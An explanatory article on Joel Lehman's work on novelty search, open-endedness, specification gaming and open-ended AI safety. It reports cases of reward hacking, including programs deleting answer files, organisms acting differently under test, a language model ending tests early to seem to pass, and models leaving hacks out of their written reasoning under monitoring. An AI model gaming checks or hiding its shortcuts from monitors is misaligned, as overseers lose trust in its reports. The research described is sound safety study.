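# Joel Lehman on open-endedness, specification gaming and "machine love"

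## Who is Joel Lehman, and why did he argue against fixed objectives?

Joel Lehman is a machine learning researcher who works on algorithms that keep producing new things without a final goal, on how to make such algorithms safe, and on what AI would have to do to be good for the people who use it. With Kenneth Stanley, his doctoral supervisor, he invented novelty search, a method that rewards behaviour unlike anything seen before and ignores progress on the task. The two also wrote a popular book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, on what that method might imply for science, schools and careers. Lehman later led work on a collection of stories in which simulated evolution found solutions its experimenters had not anticipated. He then proposed "machine love", his term for machine behaviour that supports people's growth on their own terms, without simulated feeling. Most of this work concerns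 what happens when people choose a number to stand in for something they care about, and raising the number fails to deliver it.

Lehman earned his doctorate at the University of Central Florida (UCF) with the dissertation *Evolution Through The Search For Novelty* (2012). He then did research at the University of Texas at Austin, where he also taught a course stream on AI in game design, according to UT Austin's *Joel Lehman*. In 2015 he became an assistant professor at the IT University of Copenhagen. Stochastic Labs' *Joel Lehman*, a biography from his residency there, lists him as the first employee of the start-up Geometric Intelligence and a founding member of Uber AI Labs, which Uber formed around the start-up after buying it. He later co-led the Open-Endedness team at OpenAI. He had left by 2023 and has since worked as an independent researcher. He has also evolved neural networks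 that play Atari games, and the bibliography *Joel Lehman* lists a May 2025 paper on the internal representations that deep learning produces.

### Evolutionary algorithms and deception

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on breeding. It copies candidate solutions with random changes, tests the copies, lets some of them reproduce, and repeats. The fitness function gives each candidate a score that determines whether it reproduces. To evolve a walking robot, an engineer might score each candidate by how far it travelled before falling over. The candidates in Lehman's early experiments were small neural networks, made of simple connected computing units, that turned a simulated robot's sensor readings into movements. A random change might alter the strength of a connection or add a new one.

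Using such a score assumes that a higher score means the goal is nearer. This is often true, but Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the Chinese finger trap as a counterexample. Pulling the fingers apart is the obvious move, but it doesn't work unless they are first pushed further in. If escape were scored by how far apart the fingers are, this necessary push would lower the score. Following a rising score would therefore lead search away from the solution, a problem called deception. The inward push is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, often without resembling it.

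By 2011, researchers in the field had long known about deception and had remedies for it. Some kept the population varied so that it would not all get stuck in the same dead end. Others guided the search through a series of easier tasks. Lehman and Stanley objected that the same misleading score still guides a varied population, and that a series of easier tasks needs a designer who already knows the stepping stones.

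Their alternative came from research on open-endedness, the capacity of a process to keep producing new and interesting things without a final goal. The usual example is biological evolution. In *Joel Lehman, OpenAI*, Lehman told Qiu and Albrecht that evolution has produced all the diversity of life in a single run over billions of years. Researchers in artificial life had tried to reproduce this by building simulated worlds where digital organisms compete to survive. In one, Tierra, parasites appeared and then hosts immune to them, but Tierra and similar systems all struggled to keep producing anything new. Lehman and Stanley proposed skipping the simulated world and searching for new forms directly.

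The argument against fixed objectives grew out of Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures that Stanley and his students had built. A visitor sees 15 images, clicks on one, and gets 15 variations on it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, in 2007 Stanley picked an image that looked like an alien's face and bred from it because he wanted more alien faces. After a while the round eyes moved down and started to look like wheels, and he ended up with a sports car. If he had been aiming for a car, he would never have picked the alien. Another user had bred the alien and left it on the site, as Stanley notes in *The Picbreeder Experiment*. When he traced the ancestry of other striking images, he found that nearly all of them descended from something that looked quite different.

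Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested the anecdote experimentally in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, a paper Lehman did not co-write. They took six images that users had already bred, set each one as a target, and ran Picbreeder's own algorithm again with a fitness function that scored resemblance to the target. Users had reached a picture of a skull in 74 generations of 15 images. With the skull as the target, all 20 automated runs failed to reproduce it within 30,000 generations of 150 images. All 20 runs for a butterfly also failed. Eleven runs produced a plain crescent, but the networks that drew it were about three times the size of the original.

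One objection is that the automated runs would have succeeded with a better way of comparing images. Woolley and Stanley answer that it would have made things worse, because the skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a sharper comparison would discard them sooner. That seems right, but the contest was also uneven because nobody on Picbreeder had to produce that skull. The site's users had thousands of chances to produce something striking, while the automated runs had to match one particular picture. Woolley and Stanley largely accept this. They say that users who try to breed the skull again from scratch find it virtually impossible, and suggest that the real result is the steady supply of interesting images. Searching without a target therefore isn't a dependable way to get a skull, even though selecting for resemblance works poorly too.

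### How novelty search works

On Picbreeder, people judged which images were interesting. Lehman and Stanley wanted an algorithm that could run without human judges, so they used novelty as a substitute for interestingness.

The experimenter begins by deciding how to describe a behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the coordinates of the place where it stopped. The algorithm then compares each new robot with the current population and with an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their day, finds the *k* behaviours nearest to the new one, and averages the distances:

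ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours, and ρ is its novelty. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. A robot whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters the archive permanently, and the robots with the highest novelty become the parents of the next generation. The goal is used only to check whether a robot has reached it, so that the run can stop.

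Suppose robots are moving along a line with the goal at 3.5, and earlier robots have stopped at 0, 1, 2 and 9. If k is 2, a new robot's novelty is its average distance from the two nearest of those points. Two new robots stop at 3 and 6. An algorithm that rewards closeness to the goal picks the robot at 3, which is only half a unit short. Novelty search picks the robot at 6 as the parent. That robot is 3 units from 9 and 4 units from 2, so its novelty is 3.5, while the robot at 3 is 1 unit from 2 and 2 units from 1, so its novelty is 1.5. The robot at 6 is the better choice if there is a wall just past 3 that robots can pass only by a long detour. Once 6 is in the archive, a second robot that stops there scores only 1.5, and the search has to go somewhere else.

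Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why this isn't blind wandering. First, thousands of different networks drive a robot into the same wall, and all of them count as one behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to explore than possible networks. Second, easy novelty runs out. In *AI creativity and love* (2023), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Lehman explained that the first robot to hit a wall counts as a success, then robots that hit other walls do, and eventually the only way to end up anywhere new is to steer around them. The underlying algorithm, NEAT, also helps because it starts with tiny networks and adds parts over time, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones.

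### The maze and the walking robot

For *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley designed two mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. They ran NEAT 120 times on each maze, changing only how parents were chosen: 40 runs used a fitness function that rewarded ending near the goal, 40 used novelty search, and 40 chose parents at random.

On the medium maze, novelty search and fitness-based search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average and fitness-based search needed 56,334. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. In the famous hard maze result, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, after an average of 35,109 trials, while fitness-based search succeeded in 3 and random selection in 4. On this map, knowing the distance to the goal gave no advantage over selecting at random.

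Lehman and Stanley designed that map to be deceptive, so the 39 to 3 result doesn't show how often real problems are like it. The goal also played more of a role than the slogan suggests, because somebody chose to describe each behaviour by the robot's final position, knowing that position was what mattered. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its fitness, so that all robots at the same distance from the goal counted as identical, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. The precision of the description mattered much less. With a grid so coarse that the algorithm could tell only 16 places apart, it still solved the maze, in about three times as many trials. The description has to distinguish behaviours that lead to different places, and choosing one that does so takes some knowledge of the task.

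The second experiment is better evidence on whether deception arises on its own, because nobody deliberately built a dead end into the task. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its network received only two inputs, one for each foot touching the ground, and the experimenters gave it none of the usual help, such as a built-in rhythm. The fitness function rewarded distance. Novelty search described each robot by where its centre of mass was at every second, so falling over in a new way counted for as much as walking. Over 50 runs each, novelty search's walkers covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for the fitness function, and its best covered 13.7 metres against 6.8. More than 40% of the fitness runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, in effect a lunge. The margin is far smaller than in the hard maze, and the results within each method varied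 a lot.

### Bringing performance back in

Novelty search does not directly reward refinement. Once one robot has reached the goal, a second one that gets there faster is rewarded only if its behaviour counts as different. Lehman and Stanley suggested using an ordinary objective to tune the promising solutions that novelty search finds. They also report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones.

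This compromise led to a family of algorithms called quality diversity, which collect many different solutions, each good of its kind. Lehman and Stanley built an early version in which, according to Quanta Magazine, candidates compete only against similar ones, much as worms do not compete with whales. A poor walker that hops can survive alongside a good one that strides, as long as it is the best hopper so far. Performance again affects which candidates survive, but only within a niche, so a strong candidate in one niche cannot eliminate a stepping stone in another.

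Go-Explore, which Lehman built at Uber AI Labs with Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga, Stanley and Jeff Clune, applies similar thinking to video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground labyrinth to collect keys. Points are so rare that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, had made almost no progress. Go-Explore stores each new situation it reaches, defined by the player's location and items, and the moves that led there. It then picks a stored situation, explores at random from there for a while, and stores any new situations it reaches. If it finds a quicker route to a stored situation, it replaces the old route. By 2019 it had beaten both the best previous algorithms and the human world record. Lehman, Stanley and Clune also worked with their Uber colleague Rui Wang to build POET, which generates obstacle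 courses together with the robots that cross them.

### From algorithms to institutions

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman (2015) extend the argument beyond computer science. Stanley's preface calls the book a joint effort from the earliest experiments onward, so the thesis belongs to both of them. They argue that ambitious goals are usually deceptive because the stepping stones to them look nothing like the goals themselves. Their stock example, which appears in FoAM's reading notes of the same title, is the vacuum tube. The first computers needed it, but the people who developed it were not thinking about computers, and someone trying to build a computer a century earlier would have had no reason to work on it. Stanley and Lehman advise collecting stepping stones by following what is new and interesting and keeping many paths open, without trying to say in advance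 where they lead.

The book makes an exception for modest goals. A manufacturer who wants to raise efficiency by 5% should set that as a target. Lehman made the same distinction about his own field in the Clearer Thinking interview. He said that aiming directly at a 3% gain on a benchmark can work, but that nobody knows how to aim directly at the next great neural network design.

In science, Stanley and Lehman mainly propose changing how grants are awarded. Funders usually back proposals that reviewers agree on, and agreement tends to mean that the idea is already familiar. Stanley and Lehman would set aside some of the money, though not all of it, for proposals that split the experts, since strong disagreement suggests that the outcome could be surprising. In education, they criticise standardised tests. They would rather have teachers try different approaches and share what they find,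 and they cite Finland, whose primary schools have no such tests and give teachers a good deal of freedom. Stanley told UCF (2015) that a culture of "accountability" had left people afraid to let anyone start work without knowing where it would end up.

The strength of this argument depends partly on the algorithm. Novelty only helps when it is hard to find, and in a very large space of behaviours it may not be. Lehman and Stanley showed this by removing two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could then drive off into empty space, where every slightly different heading counted as new but did nothing to help them navigate the maze, and novelty search solved only 5 runs in 100. They replied that the fitness function solved only 2, which is a weak defence. Their stronger reply was a test in the closed maze, where they recorded each robot's position 200 times per trial. This gave a description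 400 numbers long, and novelty search did about as well as before. So a long description does no harm in itself, and the problem is novelty that is too easy to find. As a remedy they proposed minimal criteria, which are basic conditions a candidate must meet before it may reproduce, much as an organism must survive. That may well work, but somebody has to choose the criteria.

In later tests on hundreds of random mazes, both novelty search and objective-driven search failed more often as the mazes got harder, though the objective-driven method did so much sooner. In their book, Stanley and Lehman draw the more radical conclusion that nothing reliably reaches a distant target, and that people should stop demanding a particular discovery and be glad of whatever they find. This is consistent, but it changes the claim. Novelty search won in the maze because it reached a goal that someone had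 fixed beforehand. If success can be anything valuable that turns up, it is much harder to say what would count as failure.

The step from mazes to institutions is weaker still. Most of the book's evidence for it is success stories, such as vacuum tubes and Nintendo's route from playing cards through taxis and instant rice to video games, with no count of the aimless projects that led nowhere. Picbreeder is the nearest thing to an institutional experiment, since real people built on each other's work there without a common aim, but a bad choice on Picbreeder wastes only a click. Large projects have also reached ambitious targets by aiming directly at them, as the Moon landing shows. Stanley and Lehman could reply that the Moon was only one stepping stone away by the 1960s. They may be right, but they offer no way to measure that distance in advance, which a funder would need to do before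 deciding whether to set a target.

Lehman is more cautious in conversation than in the book. When Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, brought up Einstein as someone who made a great leap largely alone, Lehman agreed, and added that Einstein's distance from the establishment fits the case for diversity. Greenberg also asked whether exploration that is good for a society might be bad for the explorers, most of whom fail. Lehman granted that this conflict may be real for entrepreneurs, and saw it as an argument for a stronger social safety net. That policy is sensible, but the maze experiments provide no evidence for or against it.

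The book's criticism of targets in public life also relies on a second kind of failure, which it does not clearly separate from deception. In one of its examples, the colonial government in India paid a bounty for dead snakes, and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the maze, the robot that reached the goal did get the highest score, and the difficulty was in getting there. The cobra breeders could easily earn as much as they liked from a measure that no longer matched its purpose, a problem that more patience with stepping stones would not have solved.

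## What do his stories of digital evolution show about specification gaming?

The cobra bounty is a case of specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. Unlike deception, specification gaming would not be solved by better search. The objective gives a high score to a solution the designer never intended, and a better algorithm may only find that solution sooner.

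People who work with evolutionary algorithms had run into specification gaming for decades but seldom published it. They fixed the bug, reran the experiment and told the story at conferences. To collect the stories before people forgot them, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, a researcher in Paris, asked the field's mailing lists for first-hand accounts. They received 90 and made co-authors of everyone behind the ones they chose. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 of them, and a journal version followed in 2020. The paper has more than 50 authors, and most of the experiments were other people's. Lehman, Clune and Misevic collected and sorted the stories and led the work of drawing lessons from them.

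"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its stories into four groups. In the first, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the experimenter wanted. In the second, evolution exploited a bug in a simulator or a piece of hardware. The third contains legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenter expected, including the Picbreeder car. In the fourth, digital organisms came to resemble living ones; some soft robots, for example, evolved opposing muscles and crawled like inchworms. The first two groups bear on specification gaming, and they make up only 11 of the paper's 27 headed entries, some of which contain more than one story.

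### Five cases

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies of jointed blocks and simple neural networks that moved the joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he scored each one by its average horizontal speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. When a rigid 20-metre tower topples, its centre moves 10 metres sideways, an average of one metre per second over the ten seconds, and a taller tower scores higher. Some creatures also somersaulted, which carried them further. Sims stopped this by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began, so that the energy stored in its starting pose no longer raised its score.

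Peter Krcah, who later bred similar creatures to jump, found that fixing one loophole can open another. He first scored creatures by the highest point their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that stood still. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose off the ground. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked off, toppled head first and swung its foot into the air, which improved the score nearly tenfold without any jumping.

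GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software. Its user supplies a set of tests, and the fitness function counts how many of them a candidate program passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. Many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, though all of them were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the comparison gave full marks when they were missing, so every other candidate benefited too. The researchers changed the fitness functions or banned certain operations, and eventually got working repairs.

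Charles Ofria's case took more effort to fix. He was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The surviving organisms stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs and copied at full speed everywhere else.

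This could happen without any organism having a notion of a test. The system deleted every mutant that copied itself quickly under test inputs, so the only fast mutants left to multiply were those that were fast in the normal environment but slow under test inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but speeds still rose. Some organisms now performed the tasks that made them faster only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from them in the normal environment. Tracking copying speed along each line of descent in the normal environment, and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors, fixed the problem.

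In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to it. The fitness function rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but controllers with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These controllers braked with enormous force. The simulator could not store numbers above a certain size, and a force beyond the limit could roll over to zero, as a five-digit counter goes from 99,999 to 00,000. A force that would have wrecked the plane could therefore be scored as zero. Lehman and colleagues do not mention a fix, but Feldt later proposed using evolution to find bugs in software.

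The fifth case, from the third group, ended well. Antoine Cully and his co-workers wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after an injury. In simulation, they used MAP-Elites, a quality diversity algorithm, to build a collection of gaits. It sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground and kept the fastest gait for each combination. The team assumed that no gait could have zero contact for all six feet, but MAP-Elites found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

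That gait was as unexpected as Sims's falling towers, and both met the literal terms of the task. The elbow-walker is a valid solution because the team wanted ways of moving for a robot whose legs might fail, and it supplied one. Whether a surprise is a cheat depends on the researchers' purpose, which is not part of the score. The same behaviour can be a cheat for one purpose and a valid solution for another. Researchers used MAP-Elites to see how a robot arm could move a small box with its gripper disabled, and some controllers struck the box so that the blow forced the gripper open and the arm could hold it. This spoils a study of what an arm can do without grasping, but it works well for anyone who only wants the box moved. In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place such solutions on a spectrum, with Move 37, the move with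 which the program AlphaGo astonished Go experts in its match against Lee Sedol, at the good end. They add that nobody has an objective way to tell the two ends apart.

### What Lehman and his co-authors concluded

Lehman and colleagues connect the first group of stories to Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Average speed is a good way to compare creatures that walk, but it stops being useful when an algorithm tries thousands of bodies and keeps whichever ones increase it, because exploiting a loophole is often easier than doing the task.

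Another story in the collection suggests why. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook solution steers by small corrections and needs a delicate balance between its connections. Many of the evolved robots instead reached the light by spinning, because a very large share of the possible settings produce spinning, and random changes are more likely to produce a common behaviour than a rare one. Spinning happened to be the sturdier solution here. In Sims's case, presumably far more of the possible bodies could fall over than could walk, so evolution was more likely to find falling.

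The paper's practical advice is mostly that experimenters should trust their fitness functions less and examine a set-up as an adversary would. They should also watch what their evolved robots do, since the score alone won't show whether a robot fell. Experience helps, though even seasoned researchers get comical results the first time they use a new simulator. The paper calls for careful supervision in applications where safety matters.

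In his solo paper *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) takes five problems from an earlier paper by Dario Amodei and others and asks how each arises in evolutionary algorithms. His running example is a cleaning robot. A robot that breaks a vase while cleaning has caused a negative side effect. A robot that makes new messes in order to clean them up is reward hacking. The third problem, scalable oversight, arises because accurate judgements of quality are impractical to make at every step, so people rely on easier ones. If the easier measure is a quick glance at the room, the robot may learn to hide the mess under a rug. The other two problems are avoiding disasters while learning and coping with situations that never came up in training.

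Lehman also points out that his field has largely designed these problems out of its experiments. A simulated maze usually contains only walls, so a robot in it has nothing to break. When reward hacking does occur, the experimenter patches the fitness function, perhaps meets a new exploit, patches again, and publishes only the version that worked. This wastes some time in simulation, but with a real robot among people, an early version of the fitness function could hurt someone before anyone patched it. The old problem of deception is also a safety concern, because search can get stuck on a poor and possibly harmful solution even when the fitness function is correct.

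His main remedy is to bring people back into the process. Someone who chooses which robots breed, as Picbreeder's visitors choose pictures, can reject a cheat that no formula ruled out. But people tire of choosing, so Lehman suggests training models to predict their judgements, or having people demonstrate acceptable behaviour. A model of human judgement is itself a measure, though, and a search can exploit it too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was meant to learn from human feedback to grasp an object. Instead, it hovered between the object and the camera, and the evaluators thought it had grasped the object.

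### How the stories entered safety writing

In April 2018, a month after Lehman's collection appeared, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, compiled a master list of specification gaming examples. She drew on his collection and on lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, and invited readers to send in more. The list grew from about 30 examples to around 60 by 2020. Krakovna has explained that length matters because people who hear one example tend to reply that the designer should just close the loophole, and that reply is harder to maintain after 50 examples.

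In the 2020 DeepMind post, Krakovna and colleagues use the list to argue that bugs in simulators are relevant to the real world, because the underlying fault is a false assumption that the designer never thought to check. The designer of a traffic management system, for example, might assume that the road network's software has no security holes. They also expect the problem to grow, because a stronger algorithm can find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. The term "specification gaming" has since become standard. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from a policy centre at Georgetown University, explains it to policymakers, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on assessing it.

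The stories sometimes changed in retelling. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) describes an AI trained to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms that had learned only that the two kinds alternated, and so proved unreliable in the real world. This is almost certainly a story from Lehman's collection, but there the mushrooms were items in a simulation of learning. The simulated creatures had to learn anew in each generation which items were food, and some networks simply alternated between eating and not eating. The problem went away when the researchers shuffled the order. Lehman and his co-authors had wanted a written record because word of mouth introduces errors, but within months one of their stories was being retold with a real-world failure that never happened.

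### How much the stories prove

The collection has more than enough well-documented cases to show that specification gaming can happen in many settings. They come from robotics, software repair, lens design, geophysics and video games, and from researchers who shared no common method or simulator. The people who ran the experiments told the stories themselves, often backed by published papers.

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common rather than exceptional. Working researchers may well know this from experience, but the collection can't establish it, because the organisers asked for surprises, received 90 and printed what they call the "greatest hits". Nobody counted the experiments in which the fitness function worked as intended. Failures are also underreported, since most failed fitness functions never reach print. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey to find out how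 often researchers are surprised.

The stories are also somewhat reassuring, because most of the cheats ended soon after somebody looked. Anyone can see on a video that a creature is falling over. One exception involved a group of physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Evolution produced one with all the atoms at a single point. The physicists patched their model, got a result that broke a different physical law, and gave up on the collaboration, though they could tell at once that the answer was wrong. In another exception, Ofria couldn't see the cheating in his test results and noticed it only because copying speeds in the main population were rising.

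### Cheats that are harder to see

Today's language models, which produce text and computer code, often resemble Ofria's case more than Sims's, because nobody can judge a long program at a glance. But many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers something to inspect. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI measured how often monitors caught one cheat, in which a model ended software tests early so that its work seemed to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of the cases, and one also given the reasoning caught 95%.

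However, the written reasoning is not a full record. For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. When its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only a quarter of the time on average, according to Naru News. Following a hint is not necessarily cheating, but the result shows that the reasoning can omit something that changed the answer.

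Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not produce a released model. During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who tracked only the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly level, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

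Unlike the anecdotes, these figures are out of a known total, though they come from one small run and a comparison, and the features Google counted are only indirect signs of hacking. Something similar happened in Ofria's first test. He deleted the organisms that copied themselves quickly in the test, and was left with organisms that did so only in the main population. Google penalised hacks that the model wrote about, and a larger share of the remaining hacks went unmentioned. Ofria and Google each found the problem through a second measurement that they had not used for selection. Ofria's was copying speed in the main population, and Google's was of the solutions themselves. Google gives the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI's researchers had reached much the same view in 2025, after a penalty on a model's reasoning reduced its cheating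 but did not end it, and removed all mention of cheating from the reasoning.

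## Can open-ended AI be both creative and safe?

Ofria and Google each knew what result they wanted, so they could check whether they got it. An open-ended search has no final goal to check against. Lehman has spent much of his career trying to build such searches, and in 2020 he began to ask in print whether anyone could control them.

*Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes its subject as a grand challenge that almost nobody has heard of. Open-ended evolution produced human intelligence, so a program capable of the same kind of evolution might lead to general AI, meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. This might even be easier than designing a brain directly, since the process that produced brains could be simpler to write down than a brain.

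According to the essay, an open-ended algorithm was still far off. In a maze, novelty search stops producing anything interesting within days because there are only so many places to end up. Nature has kept producing new things because its solutions create new problems. Trees, for example, were one way of surviving, and once they existed, an animal could live by reaching their high leaves. An open-ended algorithm would need to invent problems as well as solve them.

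It is also hard to tell when such an algorithm has succeeded. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced statistics for measuring open-endedness, and a simulated world called Geb later passed the most demanding of his tests. Yet people who watched worlds like Geb saw little of interest beyond creatures learning to chase each other. Stanley and his co-authors suspect that innovation is partly subjective, in which case no formula will fully capture it.

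### Systems that choose their own tasks

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) built a system that invents obstacle courses while it trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. It starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. It then makes new courses by randomly changing old ones, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump, and trains each walker on its own course. Every so often it also tests the walkers on each other's courses. If one does better than the course's own walker, its neural network replaces that walker's.

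A minimal criterion keeps the courses useful. Walkers gain points for moving forward and lose 100 for falling, and a course counts as solved when a walker finishes it with at least 230 points. POET keeps a new course only if one of its existing walkers scores between 50 and 300 on it. A lower score means the course is too hard to learn from, and a higher one means it is too easy. An earlier algorithm by Jonathan Brant and Stanley kept a maze only if some robot could already solve it. POET's rule also admits courses that no walker can finish yet.

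To test whether the detours mattered, Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers on them directly with the same optimiser. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. These walkers learned to stop at serious obstacles, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. This is another case of deception, which POET escaped by training walkers on other courses. However, the comparison is biased towards POET, because it included only courses that POET had already solved. POET also varied only five features of the terrain, so it could widen a gap but could not invent a new kind of obstacle, such as a door.

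Lehman's next system, described in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), used a language model to widen the range of possible changes. He led the work at OpenAI, with Stanley among his co-authors. Random changes to a computer program usually break it, so the team trained a language model on edits by human programmers and had it propose the changes. Each program built a simulated robot out of masses and springs. MAP-Elites, the algorithm that found the elbow-walker, kept the robot that travelled furthest among those of similar size and mass. Starting from simple hand-written programs, the system produced hundreds of thousands of programs for working robots, a domain that was not in the model's original training data. The team then used these programs to train another model that could design a robot for a given terrain.

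OMNI (2023), by Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, deals with tasks that an agent can learn but nobody would care about. An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood can go on to collect two, then three, and make measurable progress forever. OMNI therefore uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do, and picks from those where the agent is still improving. In Crafter, a simplified version of the game Minecraft, agents trained this way learned more than agents given random tasks or tasks chosen for learning progress alone. A 2025 follow-up, OMNI-EPIC, by Maxence Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune, has a language model write the code for new environments, so its tasks no longer come from a fixed list.

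In OMNI, a language model selects what is interesting, as human visitors did in Picbreeder. It probably does this better than a distance formula, but a long search could exploit its errors, as with any model of human judgement.

### Why an open-ended search is hard to steer

The 2017 essay was hopeful about safety, suggesting that creating a world where "gentle cooperation naturally flourishes" might be easier than defining human values mathematically. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) treated safety as an unsolved problem.

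Their argument starts from the fact that open-ended search is indirect. An engineer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy, but someone who wants intelligence from an open-ended search rewards something else, such as survival, and hopes that intelligence will emerge along the way. This approach deliberately creates the gap between aim and reward that Sims and Krcah created by accident. If the search produces agents that can learn, a further gap opens because those agents have drives of their own. Evolution favoured reproduction, for example, but people feel hunger and desire, and they overeat and use birth control.

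Most safety research treats it as a failure when an agent's goals diverge from the incentives that produced it. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that much of what people value, including art and justice, exists because humans did not devote themselves to maximising reproduction. They conclude that it may even be desirable for agents to outgrow their original incentives.

People judge the human case a success because they are the ones who outgrew their incentives. In an open-ended search, the agent would be the one to outgrow its incentives, not the designer, and it could do so in a direction that is bad for everyone else. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a good outcome may be more likely if there are objective moral truths that a rational agent could discover, though philosophers dispute whether there are.

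The historical evidence on steering is mixed. Cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve. An attempt to increase honey production led to killer bees. But breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. The foxes show that people can reshape what an open-ended process has produced, as long as they can select the animals they want in every generation. The example is less reassuring about a process that is already out of human control.

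Some of the dangers have no close counterpart in ordinary machine learning. An open-ended search might produce a kind of network so unfamiliar that existing inspection methods don't work on it. A search for something useful might also turn up something harmful, and that discovery would itself be an accident.

Ecoffet and colleagues give few firm recommendations and mostly propose experiments. In one, researchers would run a search for a while, split it into copies with different random seeds, and measure how much the copies diverge. If they end up similar, the search is more predictable than it looks. Another experiment would train a controller to choose the incentives of a simulated world so that its agents come to meet a stated goal. They also propose benchmarks in which a search might have to fill a list of wanted niches without finding a good solution in a forbidden one, or collect as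 many new robot behaviours as possible without testing one that hits a wall. Because these agents would train in simulation, researchers could test them inexpensively in a second, more realistic simulator before using them in the real world.

### Does surprise make a system unsafe?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) took up the subject in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, which they first posted in 2025. They use a definition from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, which depends on an observer who tries to predict what the system will produce. Write L(t, T) for the expected error when someone who has watched until time t predicts the output at a later time T. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

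Novelty: for every t < T there is a later T* with L(t, T*) > L(t, T)

Learnability: L(s, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < s < T

An observer who stops watching will eventually meet something harder to predict, while one who watches longer predicts better. Random noise fails the learnability condition because watching more of it doesn't improve predictions.

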